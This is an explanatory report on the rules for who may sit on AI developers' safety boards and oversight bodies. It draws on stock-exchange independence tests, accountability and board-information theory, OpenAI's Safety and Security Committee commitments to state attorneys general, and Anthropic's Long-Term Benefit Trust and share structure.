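# Composition and Qualification Rules for AI Lab Safety Boards and External Oversight Bodies

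## What membership rules are and which bodies they govern

Companies that develop advanced AI systems mostly decide for themselves whether a new model is safe enough to release. Oversight bodies are groups inside or outside the company that check those decisions. Membership rules are the written provisions on who may belong to an oversight body. They cover what members must know, which ties to the company disqualify a person, who chooses the members and who can dismiss them. They may appear in a statute, a stock exchange's listing standards, a company's charter or a contract.

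Membership rules exist because of a conflict of interest. A developer earns money from the models it releases, and *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) warns that commercial pressure might lead companies to cut corners on safety. An overseer who earns income from the developer, or hopes to, may feel some of the same pressure. Membership is one of five design choices the paper discusses, along with a body's responsibilities, legal structure, decision-making and resources. Even suitable members can only advise if they have no power to delay a release.

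Most of the vocabulary comes from the supervision of company accounts. After a run of accounting scandals, the US Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, which led to detailed federal rules on which directors may supervise a company's auditors. Stock exchanges wrote related rules for boards as a whole. These are still the most detailed membership rules that apply to any AI developer. They have long applied to Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta, and they have applied to Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, since it began trading on the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November 2026 (The Tech Portal, *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since*, 2026).

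### Five kinds of oversight body

A board committee is the oversight body closest to management. Its members are directors of the company and have whatever powers the board gives them. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC), along with the full board, has the authority to delay a release until the company has addressed safety concerns, according to *An update on our safety & security practices* (OpenAI, 2024).

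Some companies give a trust part of the power to choose directors, who supervise the company's managers. The trustees do not manage the company themselves. The Tech Portal reports that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) holds a single special share that lets it elect four of the company's seven directors.

An advisory council has less power because its role is to give opinions. Schuett and colleagues observe that an ethics board usually cannot force the board of directors to do anything. One example of an advisory council was Google's Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, which Google closed one week after announcing it, amid objections to some of its members.

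Outside auditors and evaluators examine a developer's models or procedures, usually under an agreement with the developer. In 2024 OpenAI said it was developing collaborations with outside safety organisations for independent assessments of its models. In these arrangements the "member" is often a whole firm, so a membership rule has to cover the firm's finances as well as the people it sends.

Public expert panels work for a government. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, provides for a scientific panel of independent experts to advise the officials who supervise general-purpose AI models. Developers do not appoint or pay these panels, but panel members may have worked for a developer or taken research money from one.

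### The parts of a membership rule

A complete membership rule has nine parts, and few oversight bodies have all nine in writing. The audit committee of a listed US company, the group of directors that supervises the accounts and the outside auditor, comes closer than most. It is governed by the Listed Company Manual of the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) and by Rule 10A-3 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator. The rule appears in the government's online code of regulations (eCFR) as *Listing standards relating to audit committees*. The table applies the nine parts to an audit committee under these two texts.

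| Part of the rule | Answer for an audit committee on the New York exchange |
|---|---|
| Who may sit | Directors of the company only; at least three of them |
| Who may not sit | Anyone who fails the exchange's director test, takes a consulting fee from the company or is an affiliate of it |
| What a member must know | Every member needs financial literacy, or must gain it within a reasonable time; at least one needs accounting or financial management expertise |
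| Whose interests the member serves | The texts list tasks, such as hiring and overseeing the auditor; company law supplies the duty |
| Who appoints | A nominating committee of independent directors selects or recommends candidates for the board, and shareholders vote |
| For how long | No limit on years of service |
| Who can remove | Company law and the company's own documents settle this |
| Who checks compliance | The board judges its own members; the company must promptly tell the exchange of any material breach that an executive officer learns of |
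| What follows a breach | A chance to cure the defect, then a bar on listing the company's shares |

The entry on interests is part of what lawyers call a role definition, a written statement of a member's duties, the member's powers, and the people or purposes the member serves. A role definition can change what the same person ought to do in the same seat. For example, Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance investors' interests against a wider public purpose, so a director there can cite that purpose when voting to hold back a profitable model.

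Appointment matters because whoever chooses the members can often remove them as well. Shareholders elect most company directors, whereas the LTBT fills its own vacancies. Anthropic announced that the trust had appointed Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the US Federal Reserve, as its newest member. A trust that chooses its own successors does not depend on management for its seats, but it also does not answer to any outside voters.

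The entry on compliance shows a weakness in even this mature system. The board decides whether its own members count as "independent". The exchange learns of a material breach from the company, which has no duty to report it until an executive officer becomes aware of it.

A membership rule can set requirements for each member and for the body as a whole. A qualification rule states what an individual must know or have done, such as the requirement that every audit committee member be able to read financial statements. A composition rule concerns the make-up of the whole body, such as the requirement that the committee include at least one accounting expert. If that expert resigns, the committee is in breach even if every remaining member is fully qualified. An independence requirement, which bars or limits people with stated ties to the company, can affect both individual qualification and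 board composition. Suppose four of a board's seven directors are independent, and one of the four accepts a $130,000 consulting contract from the company. She no longer qualifies as independent, which leaves the board with three independent directors out of seven, short of the majority that NYSE requires.

Composition rules can also give a body a range of expertise that no single candidate has. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* describes such a plan for the LTBT, with five trustees whose expertise would range from national security and AI safety to social enterprise and public policy. A binding rule would need to specify how many trustees must come from each field and who decides whether a candidate's background qualifies.

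### How the stock exchanges test independence

NYSE's test for director independence combines an open standard with fixed bars. Under the open standard, a director is independent only if the board affirmatively finds that the director has no material relationship with the company. The manual lists commercial, banking, consulting, legal, charitable and family relationships, among others, for boards to consider. The fixed bars exclude certain people regardless of the board's view. Most have a three-year look-back period, meaning that a tie within the past three years disqualifies someone.

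A director fails the test if she worked for the company within those three years, or if an immediate family member was an executive officer there. She also fails if she or a family member received more than $120,000 in direct compensation from the company in any twelve months of the period, excluding directors' fees and pensions for earlier service. Other bars cover ties to the company's auditor and executives of two companies sitting on each other's pay committees. Finally, a director fails if she works for a business that trades with the company and, in any of the last three financial years, paid it or received from it more than $1 million or 2% of that business's gross revenue, whichever is greater.

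The phrase "whichever is greater" makes the last test lenient for small firms. For an evaluation company with revenue of $10 million, 2% is $200,000, so the $1 million threshold applies. The company could earn $900,000 from a developer, 9% of its revenue, without triggering the bar for an employee who sits on the developer's board.

Nasdaq's payment test has the same three-year window and dollar limit as NYSE's. It counts compensation that a director or a family member accepted within any twelve months of those three years, with certain exceptions. Nasdaq raised its limit from $100,000 to $120,000 (SEC, 2008), and NYSE's manual still uses $120,000 in 2026.

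Rule 10A-3 adds a stricter test for audit committees on both exchanges. Members may not accept any consulting, advisory or other compensatory fee from the company, however small, apart from pay for serving on the board and its committees. Fixed retirement pay for past service does not normally count. Members also may not be affiliated persons, meaning people who control the company, are under its control, or share a controller with it. Under a safe harbour in the eCFR text, a person who owns no more than 10% of any class of voting shares and is not an executive officer does not count as controlling the company. Owning more than 10% creates no presumption either way.

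The audit committee test is stricter about payments, but it applies only to current relationships. FindLaw's *SEC Adopts Final Rules Requiring Listing Standards for Audit Committee Independence* explains that the SEC expected the exchanges to add look-back periods. The test also covers fewer relatives. NYSE counts spouses, parents, children, siblings, most in-laws and anyone who shares the director's home, other than domestic staff. Rule 10A-3 treats fees paid to a member's spouse, minor children or children who live with the member as fees paid to the member.

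A hypothetical case shows how the tests apply together. An AI developer listed on the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) wants a professor of machine learning on its board. She consults for the company at $100,000 a year. That is below the $120,000 threshold, so it does not automatically disqualify her, and the board may call her independent if it finds the relationship immaterial. The federal rule keeps her off the audit committee while the contract runs, but not if she ends it the day before her appointment. Her brother, an engineer at the developer, earns several times her salary. That does not automatically disqualify her either, because NYSE disregards a family member's pay as an ordinary employee and the federal rule's list of relatives omits siblings. The developer has also given $50 million to her university. NYSE does not treat gifts to tax-exempt organisations as payments, and it requires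 disclosure of large ones only if the director is an executive officer of the recipient, which a professor is not. The board should weigh the gift under the open standard, but the board itself decides whether she is independent.

These rules phase in for a newly listed company. Nasdaq (2024), in a proposal to restate its own schedule, asked for one qualifying audit committee member by the first day of trading. Rule 10A-3 requires a majority of the committee to qualify within 90 days after the company's registration takes effect, and the whole committee within a year.

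Other requirements do not apply at all to a "controlled company", where a single person, group or company holds more than half of the votes for directors. On the New York exchange, such a company does not need a majority of independent directors or independent nominating and pay committees, but it must still follow the audit committee rules. Nasdaq has a similar exemption. According to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026), Anthropic qualifies for the exemption because of the LTBT's power over board seats, and has used it to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the nominating committee. The trust, which Anthropic describes as an independent check on the company, therefore also frees it from a rule that would have kept its executives out of the selection of directors.

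### Formal and actual independence

Someone who passes tests like these has formal independence, meaning independence as the written rule defines it. Members have actual independence if, in practice, they decide without deferring to the people they oversee. Documents can establish formal independence, but establishing actual independence requires evidence of how members behave when they disagree with management, which outsiders seldom see. In its 2024 announcement, OpenAI calls the SSC an "independent Board oversight committee" and names its members, but does not define "independent".

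NYSE concedes that no rule can anticipate every circumstance that might signal a conflict of interest. The most obvious omission from its fixed bars for directors is friendship. A pay committee hiring an adviser must consider any "business or personal relationship" between the adviser and the company's executives under the manual, but the fixed bars for directors contain no such phrase. A board could treat a director's close friendship with the chief executive as material under the open standard, but it doesn't have to, and the directors who decide may also be the chief executive's friends.

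The fixed bars apply to past ties for only three years, so even a person who spent a whole career at the company can pass them three years after leaving. They don't cover expected future work, so a director who expects a well-paid post at the developer next year can also pass every one. The usual remedy is a cooling-off period, which a person must wait out before moving between an overseer and the organisation it oversees. Neither the director test nor Rule 10A-3 imposes one on departing directors.

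Ideology is a harder case. One director may believe that the safest course is to build powerful AI quickly, ahead of less careful rivals, and another that nobody should build it yet. Both can pass the tests above. It is far from clear that a rule should exclude either, since members are often appointed for their views about risk. But a board whose members all share the chief executive's outlook could also pass every test and rarely challenge a decision.

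The NYSE says its concern is independence from management, so it does not treat even a large shareholding, by itself, as a bar to being an independent director. That makes sense where the danger is that executives will enrich themselves at shareholders' expense. A safety overseer faces a different danger, because delaying a model may cost both shareholders and executives money. At Anthropic's offer price, which valued the company at about $1.1 trillion on shares outstanding, a 1% stake would be worth about $11 billion, and its owner could still be an independent director under a test like the NYSE's. Members of Anthropic's LTBT, by contrast, have no financial stake in the company.

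Formal tests can also exclude people who would have been independent in practice. The exchange treats a researcher who resigned from a developer two years ago in protest at its safety decisions as a recent employee. That researcher cannot count as an independent director there for another year, although an executive who retired on friendly terms four years ago can.

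## How a written rule can make overseers and their appointers answerable: the theory

A membership rule has force only if somebody can make the company explain an appointment that breaks it. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) describes accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, the person or body to which the actor answers. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Courts, parliaments, auditors, professional bodies and journalists can all serve as forums.

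Bovens writes of "consequences" rather than "sanctions" because some effective forums cannot punish anyone. An ombudsman, for example, exposes mismanagement and leaves parliament to put pressure on the minister. Vetoes and bad publicity also count as consequences. But if no consequence is possible, the actor is only supplying information. Openness alone is not accountability on this definition either, because no particular forum has to examine what the actor publishes. A developer that posts its overseers' biographies online tells the public who they are without having to explain to any particular forum why it chose them.

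Oversight of an AI developer involves at least three accountability relationships. Managers answer to the oversight body for the models they release. The body's members answer to someone for how well they oversee, and whoever appointed them answers to someone for the choice. Bovens finds similar chains in democratic government, where a minister calls civil servants to account and then answers to parliament. In a company the chain can end earlier. The Anthropic directors elected by the LTBT answer to it, but no body above the LTBT could vote out trustees who choose badly.

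A membership rule is a form of control rather than accountability in Bovens's sense, because it operates in advance and he reserves "accountability" for explanations after the fact. It can affect oversight by changing who gets a seat, by limiting what the appointer may do, or by giving outsiders a written standard for judging an appointment or a decision.

### Changing who gets a seat

In *Electoral Accountability and the Control of Politicians*, Fearon (1999) distinguishes two ways that elections might improve government, by selecting good types of politician or by sanctioning poor performance. He argues that selection is the more plausible account under two conditions: voters can barely observe what politicians do or tell whether it serves the public, and candidates differ in ways that voters can partly detect. Oversight bodies fit the first condition well, since most of their disagreements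 with management happen in private. The second is more doubtful, because the facts a written rule can screen on, such as past employment, help only if they correlate with a willingness to object.

Suppose that, of 100 candidates for a seat, 50 would stand up to management and 50 would defer to it. A rule against recent employees and consultants excludes 30 of the deferential candidates and 10 of the others. Of the 60 left, 40 would stand up to management, so a random draw has a two-in-three chance of picking one of them, up from one in two. If the rule had excluded 20 from each group, the pool would have shrunk but the odds would have stayed the same.

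Appointers choose members rather than drawing them at random, however. One who wants a deferential member still has 20 eligible candidates and needs only one who will defer. Screening therefore protects against careless appointments much better than against an appointer who is looking for deference.

### Limiting the appointer

A rule can narrow the appointer's choice by barring its favourites or by requiring a skill it would rather do without. It can also give the choice to somebody else, such as a nominating committee without executives. The economist Vlaicu (2009) modelled a related question, whether voters control a government better by electing its head directly or by electing a legislature that appoints one. In the model, the indirect arrangement can do better even though the legislature may have aims of its own. Its advantage is clearer when policy issues are complex and the legislature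 is independent of the executive. AI safety decisions are complex, but the model concerns officials who govern rather than overseers. An overseer's appointer needs to be independent of the company as well as of the overseer, because an intermediate appointer that management controls adds no check.

Power over removal matters as much as power over appointment. If a chief executive can dismiss an overseer at will, the overseer must explain herself to the chief executive and may face consequences for her answer. That relationship meets every part of Bovens's test, but it makes the overseer answerable to the person she is supposed to oversee. A rule can prevent this by giving overseers a fixed term and allowing dismissal only for stated causes and only by someone outside management.

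Making overseers answerable to a better forum also has a drawback. Maskin and Tirole's *The Politician and the Judge* compares officials who face re-election with those who do not. Re-election lets the public screen and discipline officials, but it may also lead them to pander to public opinion and give too little weight to minorities' welfare. Similarly, an overseer who needs shareholders' votes might approve a profitable model against her own judgement, and one who needs public approval might block a harmless model after a frightening news story.

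Making members answer for how they decide can reduce this danger. Bovens separates accountability for procedure from accountability for the product, which here would be the verdict on a model. A role definition could require an overseer to read the test results, declare her conflicts of interest and give written reasons, while protecting her from dismissal over her conclusions. This protection is incomplete because an appointer who dislikes her conclusions can usually find some fault in her procedure.

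### Giving outsiders a standard

A rule's wording determines how much use outsiders can make of it. "Members shall have relevant expertise" gives a critic almost nothing to check, whereas "At least two members shall have spent three years testing AI systems for dangerous capabilities" lets a journalist compare the rule with the members' careers in an afternoon. Bovens considers legal accountability the least ambiguous kind for much the same reason, because courts apply detailed standards already set out in statutes and precedents.

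The consequences of a breach depend on who finds it. A court or regulator may be able to undo the appointment. A journalist can publish the facts, and an employee can cite the rule in an internal complaint, but both then need someone with more power to act. Bovens describes a similar arrangement for audit offices and ombudsmen, which have few powers to enforce compliance and draw their influence from the minister or parliament they report to. Where no court or regulator has authority over a developer's voluntary rule, there may be no one with the power to act on a reported breach.

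Outsiders also need to know whom to question. A decision may pass through several committees and some of the people involved may leave, until no individual clearly made it. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands. A rule can help by naming the person who certifies that a candidate is eligible and by requiring a record of each member's vote. Bovens thinks it fairest to judge people on their own contributions. But many oversight committees are small, and he accepts that holding every member responsible for the whole can suit a small body that decides collectively.

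This third route can work without any complaint, because many actors anticipate a forum's judgement and adjust beforehand. An appointer who expects to defend a candidate in public may drop a weak one. But the appointer may also respond by choosing candidates who meet the wording of the rule and little else. Bovens also warns that too much emphasis on integrity controls can lead to proceduralism, which makes an organisation less effective. He describes a further problem of "many eyes", in which an actor answers to several forums that apply different criteria. An overseer who answers to investors, a regulator and the public has this problem unless her role definition specifies whose interests come first.

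### Why managers may tell an independent board less

An overseer can only object to what she knows about, and much of what she knows comes from the managers she oversees. *A Theory of Friendly Boards* (Adams and Ferreira, 2007) examines this problem in company boards. It assumes that a board both advises and monitors the chief executive, who has information he can disclose or withhold. If he discloses it, the board advises him better but also monitors him more intensively. An independent board is a tougher monitor, so he may be reluctant to share information with it. In this model, a board friendly to management can therefore be the best one to have.

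In a simplified version of the trade-off, let V be the value of the board's advice to the chief executive, L his loss when the board overrules him, and D the amount by which disclosure raises the chance of that happening. He discloses if V is greater than D × L, his expected loss from disclosure. If V is 2 and L is 10, he discloses to a friendly board, where D is 0.1 and the expected loss is 1, but not to an independent board, where D is 0.4 and the expected loss is 4.

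The argument is weaker where the chief executive does not control the information. Overseers who can run their own tests on a model, or speak to staff in private, lose less when he says nothing. The argument also assumes that he wants the overseers' advice. A safety committee may have little to offer that he values. V is then close to zero, and he has little reason to confide even in a friendly committee. It is more important for such a committee to avoid depending on voluntary disclosure than to be friendly.

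The model of friendly boards concerns what is best for a company's shareholders, but most of the harm from a dangerous AI system could fall on other people. If a friendly committee hears about a hazard and still lets the release go ahead, the information has not protected them. Researchers have tested whether managers at real companies actually withhold information in this way.

### Formal authority without information

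Someone with the right to make a decision can have little control over it if they don't understand it. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) call the right to decide formal authority and effective control over decisions real authority. In their model, a principal holds formal authority and an agent proposes projects. Their examples include a board and its management.

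Neither party knows at the start which project is best. By investigating, the principal becomes fully informed with probability E and the agent with probability e, and both find higher probabilities more costly. The principal's favourite project is worth B to her. The agent's favourite is worth αB to her on average, where α lies between 0 and 1 and measures how closely their interests agree. Before the cost of investigating, the principal can expect

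E × B + (1 − E) × e × αB.

The first term covers the cases in which she is informed and picks her own favourite. The second covers those in which only the agent is informed and she approves whatever he proposes. Approval is rational for her because αB is more than she would get from doing nothing, and she might choose something worse by herself. The agent therefore has real authority with probability (1 − E) × e. If E is 0.2 and e is 0.9, his choice prevails 72% of the time, although she always holds the formal right to decide. Her choice prevails 20% of the time, and in the remaining 8% neither is informed and nothing happens.

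The agent gains more real authority when the principal has too many matters to supervise, because she learns less about each. The agent also gains authority when a project is urgent, because the sooner it will become obsolete, the less time the principal spends investigating before she approves it. A part-time committee reviewing a model days before its planned release could easily face both conditions. Adding overseers may not help, because when several principals share the benefit of a good decision, each has less reason to investigate, and total monitoring can fall.

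Aghion and Tirole also reach a conclusion about communication similar to the friendly-boards result. Let β be the fraction of his private benefit that the agent can expect if the principal's favourite project goes ahead. An agent under her authority gains from helping her become informed only if β is greater than e. He keeps his information to himself when their goals are far apart, but when they agree closely he may be more forthcoming than if he held the authority himself.

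In the model, the agent also puts less effort into finding good projects when the principal intervenes more often. Aghion and Tirole contrast this with monitoring for known wrongs such as embezzlement, where closer checks unambiguously improve behaviour. Safety oversight includes both kinds of work. Checking that a developer ran a required test is ordinary monitoring, while judging whether an unfamiliar capability is dangerous requires the developer's staff to put effort into investigating it.

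The uninformed principal approves the agent's proposal because it is, on average, better for her than nothing. This assumption deserves particular attention in the case of AI because it may not hold if one of the possible projects would be a disaster. In a footnote, Aghion and Tirole consider a case in which one of three relevant projects would cause the principal a loss. If the agent's evidence is "hard", meaning that she can verify it, she can refuse to approve anything until he shows that his proposal is not the harmful one. She can then use her formal authority to get information from him even though she started with none.

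This suggests a partial answer to the problem of silent managers, which is to hold a release until the overseers are satisfied. Managers who say little would then delay the release, whereas they gain by saying little if it goes ahead unless the overseers object. The answer is only partial because evidence that an AI system is safe is often hard to verify. Overseers who cannot tell good evidence from bad would have to refuse every release or trust the developer's account, so expertise remains important even with a strong veto.

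### A worked example

The table below combines these arguments using invented numbers. Suppose a model has a serious hazard and a single overseer can stop its release. The chance that she stops it is her access to information, times her ability to recognise the hazard, times her willingness to object. The last column halves access for the two independent members, as might happen if managers told them less.

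| Overseer | Access | Recognition | Willingness | Chance of stopping the hazard | Chance if independents get half the access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert insider | 1 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Independent lay member | 1 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| Independent expert | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.32 |

With full access, the insider, who lacks independence, and the lay member, who lacks expertise, do equally badly. A rule that required only one of these qualities could therefore replace one of them with the other without improving oversight. The independent expert does far better, though few people who know frontier AI well have no ties to a developer. If her access is halved while the insider keeps full access, she loses more than half of her advantage, but she does worse than the insider only if her access falls below 0.375. The lay member does worse than the insider as soon as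 she loses any access.

Multiplying the three numbers is correct if each is conditional on the step before, so that the second is the chance of recognising a hazard given access to the evidence and the third is the chance of objecting given recognition. But the numbers are not fixed, and changing one can change another. In the friendly-boards model, a greater willingness to object reduces access. Expertise may raise willingness, since someone sure of her facts finds it easier to contradict a chief executive, and a loyal insider may avoid looking closely at unwelcome evidence. The formula also leaves out false alarms, so a member who objected to every model would score perfectly on willingness.

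It also describes only one person, and committees behave differently. Suppose the insider and the lay member sit on a committee together with full access, their chances are independent, and each tells the other about any hazard she recognises. The probability that at least one of them recognises the hazard is 0.86, as is the probability that at least one is willing to object. If a single objection stops the release, the committee succeeds about 74% of the time, more often than the independent expert alone. If both members must object, it succeeds about 21% of the time, less often than either would alone. A composition rule that mixes skills can therefore help or hurt, depending on the voting rule and on whether the more expert member shares what she knows.

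### What the evidence could show

These arguments lead to testable predictions. If rules work mainly by selection, members who satisfy an independence requirement should object more often than members who don't, even when the same person appoints both. If the appointer matters more, members with identical credentials should behave differently depending on who appointed them and who can dismiss them. Specific written standards should lead to more challenges and reversals than vague ones, but only where someone other than the appointer can act on a breach.

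The information models imply that independent members should help most where they can easily learn about the business, and may do harm where they rely on management to explain it. Expertise should also help more in members who are willing to use it. In the worked example, raising recognition from 0.3 to 0.8 adds 0.40 to the independent member's chance of stopping a hazard but only 0.15 to the insider's. People who know beforehand that they must justify a decision should prepare it more carefully than people who find out afterwards, and should lean towards the forum's opinion if they know it.

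Real authority will be the hardest of these to measure. Aghion and Tirole suggest counting how often superiors overrule subordinates, but they point out that subordinates hold back proposals they expect to fail. An oversight body that has never stopped a release might be powerless, or managers might take it so seriously that they bring it only models they expect to pass. Aghion and Tirole also suggest questionnaires and looking at whom the decisions benefit, which could help tell these two cases apart.

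## What the rules say for boards inside AI developers

OpenAI's written rules on safety oversight come mostly from a negotiation with two state governments. OpenAI started in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit with a mission to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. In 2024 it planned a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of its for-profit business. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who oversee charities, reviewed the plan. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) explains that the state's attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, which in OpenAI's case means everyone.

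After the reviews, OpenAI kept its nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, in control of a new public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group. The attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed not to object, and OpenAI made written commitments to each. The commitments to California are in a memorandum of understanding between the nonprofit and the state's attorney general, dated 27 October 2025 (California Attorney General, 2025). Delaware's list is shorter and mostly matches California's.

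### The Safety and Security Committee at OpenAI

The Foundation and the company each have a board, and the same person can sit on both. The Foundation's board has the sole power to appoint the company's directors. It can also replace them at any time, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. The memorandum applies "sole" only to appointment, so it leaves open whether investors could also remove a director. The Foundation has these powers as long as it keeps a special class of shares, which only its own board can decide to give up.

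The SSC is a committee of the Foundation's board. It can require safety measures, up to halting a release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds permit the release. The Foundation and the company must also sign a contract giving the committee an "effective approval right" over the company's safety and security actions. If this means the company cannot release an AI model until the committee agrees, the right is the kind that can lead managers to share information in Aghion and Tirole's model. But the right only has to be "consistent with current practice", which the memorandum does not describe. OpenAI must give the contract to the California Attorney General and has no duty to publish it.

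On safety and security issues, an unusually strict rule requires the company's directors and the SSC's members to consider only the mission, not investors' profits or any other interest. On other business, the directors also weigh investors' interests. Their duties therefore depend on whether an issue counts as safety, and the memorandum does not assign anyone to settle disagreements about that. Suppose managers want to cut a model's testing from eight weeks to four to match a rival's release date. Directors who see this as a safety question must ignore the revenue at stake, even though colleagues who see it as a scheduling question may consider it.

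The memorandum sets few rules on who may sit on the committee, even though the committee can stop a model. The only conditions apply to the chair, who must be a Foundation director and must not sit on the company's board. Other members need not be independent or have any particular expertise, and there is no minimum number of them. OpenAI has accepted a stricter rule for the company's own committees on audit and risk, pay, and nominations, which may contain only independent directors.

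Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was a member of the SSC when OpenAI set it up in May 2024. He was no longer on it that September, when OpenAI announced that Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning, would chair the committee, with Adam D'Angelo, Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman as the other members. Altman's departure removed the committee's most obvious conflict of interest, since he had been overseeing releases he was responsible for as chief executive. But he is still a Foundation director, and nothing in the memorandum, signed a year later, would prevent the board from putting him back on the committee as an ordinary member.

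The memorandum does define independence for the company's board, which must have a majority of independent directors. Independent directors may not be employees or managers, and they must have no relationship or interest that "could compromise their judgment". On its face this test is broader than the New York Stock Exchange's, because it is not limited to relationships with the company, but it has no look-back period and no limit on payments. An executive who resigned last week would automatically fail the exchange's test. At OpenAI, the company's board would decide whether her past employment could compromise her judgement.

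The rules on information are stronger. The SSC's chair may attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees. He receives everything the directors regularly receive, and any other material they get on AI safety. The Foundation can also ask the company for access to its staff, research and models where it reasonably needs them for its mission. If they disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's whole board decides. Such access would make overseers less dependent on what managers choose to disclose, but most members of the board that settles these disputes may also be directors of the company.

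The California Attorney General can enforce these commitments. Disputes go to a court in San Francisco, and OpenAI cannot end the agreement without the Attorney General's written consent. The Attorney General can also hire experts at the Foundation's expense to review certain major transactions, such as a change in who controls the company. Most voluntary commitments give no outside body powers like these. But only the Attorney General and the nonprofit are parties to the agreement, so an employee or journalist who noticed a breach would have to persuade the Attorney General to act.

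The reporting duties are less well targeted. OpenAI must give California advance notice of any material change to the SSC's authority, but not of a change in its membership, so it could replace a sceptical member with a compliant one without telling the state first. OpenAI must also notify Delaware of significant changes in corporate governance, which may or may not include a change in the SSC's membership. Members of a different Foundation committee, on mission and strategy, must be available to meet California's officials twice a year, and senior company staff must be available four times a year. The memorandum does not require such meetings with the SSC.

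### The one-year deadline and Paul Christiano's appointment

Both states wanted some separation between the two boards. Delaware requires at least two Foundation directors, including the SSC's chair, to be off the company's board within a year of the restructuring. Kolter already qualified, so OpenAI needed one more such director by late October 2026.

The OpenAI Foundation announced that David Vélez, founder of the digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, chief executive of the bank BNY, would join both boards, so neither counted toward Delaware's condition. In September 2026, the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, who researches AI alignment (trying to make AI systems act as people intend), to its board and the SSC. He is a non-voting observer on the company's board, so he and Kolter gave the Foundation the two directors it needed who were not also directors of the company. OpenAI met the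 condition about seven weeks early.

California's wording is harder to apply because "current" is ambiguous. It requires "at least one current NFP director (in addition to the SSC Chair)" to serve only on the board of the NFP, meaning the nonprofit. If "current" means a director when the parties signed in October 2025, Christiano does not count, and one of the earlier directors should have left the company's board. If it means a director when the deadline arrives, Christiano counts. The second reading fits the clause's purpose better, because a newcomer separates the boards as well as a long-serving member would. OpenAI has therefore probably met California's condition as well. Neither state's published terms require anyone to confirm this publicly.

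Even so, the condition requires little. OpenAI's structure page listed eight Foundation directors before these three appointments. If all eight remain, there are now 11, and up to nine may also sit on the company's board. The other two could lose every vote nine to two. They would make up a larger share of the SSC, two of five members if the other three from 2024 still serve, but would still be a minority.

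Christiano's career shows why formal independence tests usually have a time limit. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, so a stock exchange's three-year bar on former employees would no longer apply to him. A permanent bar would have excluded one of the few people who know both the technical problem and the company. The Foundation's announcement does not mention his pay, his term of office or, most important for judging his independence, whether he still has any financial interest from his years at OpenAI.

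Christiano's willingness to disagree is easier to judge than most candidates' because he has published his views. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) puts the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% in the next year and 15% in the next three. He describes these figures as subjective beliefs rather than the output of a model. He also writes that the industry, including OpenAI, is not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, and that outsiders should judge developers by behaviour and results they can verify. Someone who says this on joining a board is not an obvious choice if the appointer wants deference. But no rule required OpenAI to choose such a person, and it could choose someone quite different next time. His observer's seat is also less secure than Kolter's, since the memorandum guarantees one only to the chair.

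Christiano is also a senior technical adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government body that evaluates advanced models. According to a footnote to the announcement, he will recuse himself in that role from all OpenAI-related matters and all model evaluations. This recusal, a withdrawal from decisions because of a conflict of interest, protects the government from his tie to OpenAI but does not limit his work on the SSC, which is entirely about OpenAI. It also means the public loses his help in evaluating any developer's models. Neither the announcement nor his own statement mentions a cooling-off period after he leaves either post.

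### Anthropic's trust and its five classes of shares

OpenAI's parent organisation, which shares most of the company's directors, has the power to appoint them. Anthropic gave that power to a trust whose members do not sit on the company's board. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* says it did so because becoming a public benefit corporation lets directors weigh the public's interests but does not make them directly accountable to anyone except stockholders. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) describes the original plan, in which the trust would elect gradually more directors.

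Anthropic published its registration statement, the document a company files before selling shares to the public, in October 2026 and amended it on 2 November. The Irish Times' *Anthropic shares jump 17% after record Wall Street listing* (2026) confirms that the company went public. On the first day of trading, The Tech Portal described the same division of power as the earlier filings, with four of the seven board seats for the trust and 50.1% of the general vote for the founders. The table sets out the five share classes, drawing on NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* and *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the filing by the newsletter writer thezvi.

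| Class | Who holds it | Say in choosing directors | Share in profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | The LTBT | Elects and removes a majority, four of seven | None |
| F | A company owned by seven founders | 50.1% of the vote for the other directors | None |
| A | Public investors, and the founders personally | One vote per share, 49.9% of that vote in total | Yes |
| N | Business partners, including Google and Amazon | None, except where the law requires it | Yes |
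| E | Employees other than the founders | None in ordinary elections; votes on some special matters | None |

The structure gives investors very little influence over the board. Google and Amazon each hold stakes worth more than $100 billion, and Class N shares carry no vote for directors. Public investors can vote, but the founders can outvote all of them combined. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out that the seven founders decide by majority, so any four of them control the Class F share and therefore the election of the directors the trust does not choose.

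The Class F share pays nothing, but the founders who vote it each have a holding worth more than $20 billion on paper, according to the Irish Times. The trustees are not allowed to hold any financial stake in Anthropic. In principle, then, the trustees choose four directors and gain nothing from a profitable release, while the founders choose three and could gain billions.

The trust's majority may be less secure than it appears. In thezvi's account, one of the four Class T seats is "trickier" than the rest. If the trust needs another party's agreement to fill that seat, it freely chooses only three directors, the same number as the founders, and the majority depends on who fills the shared seat. This might never matter on ordinary questions, but it could decide a vote to hold back an important model.

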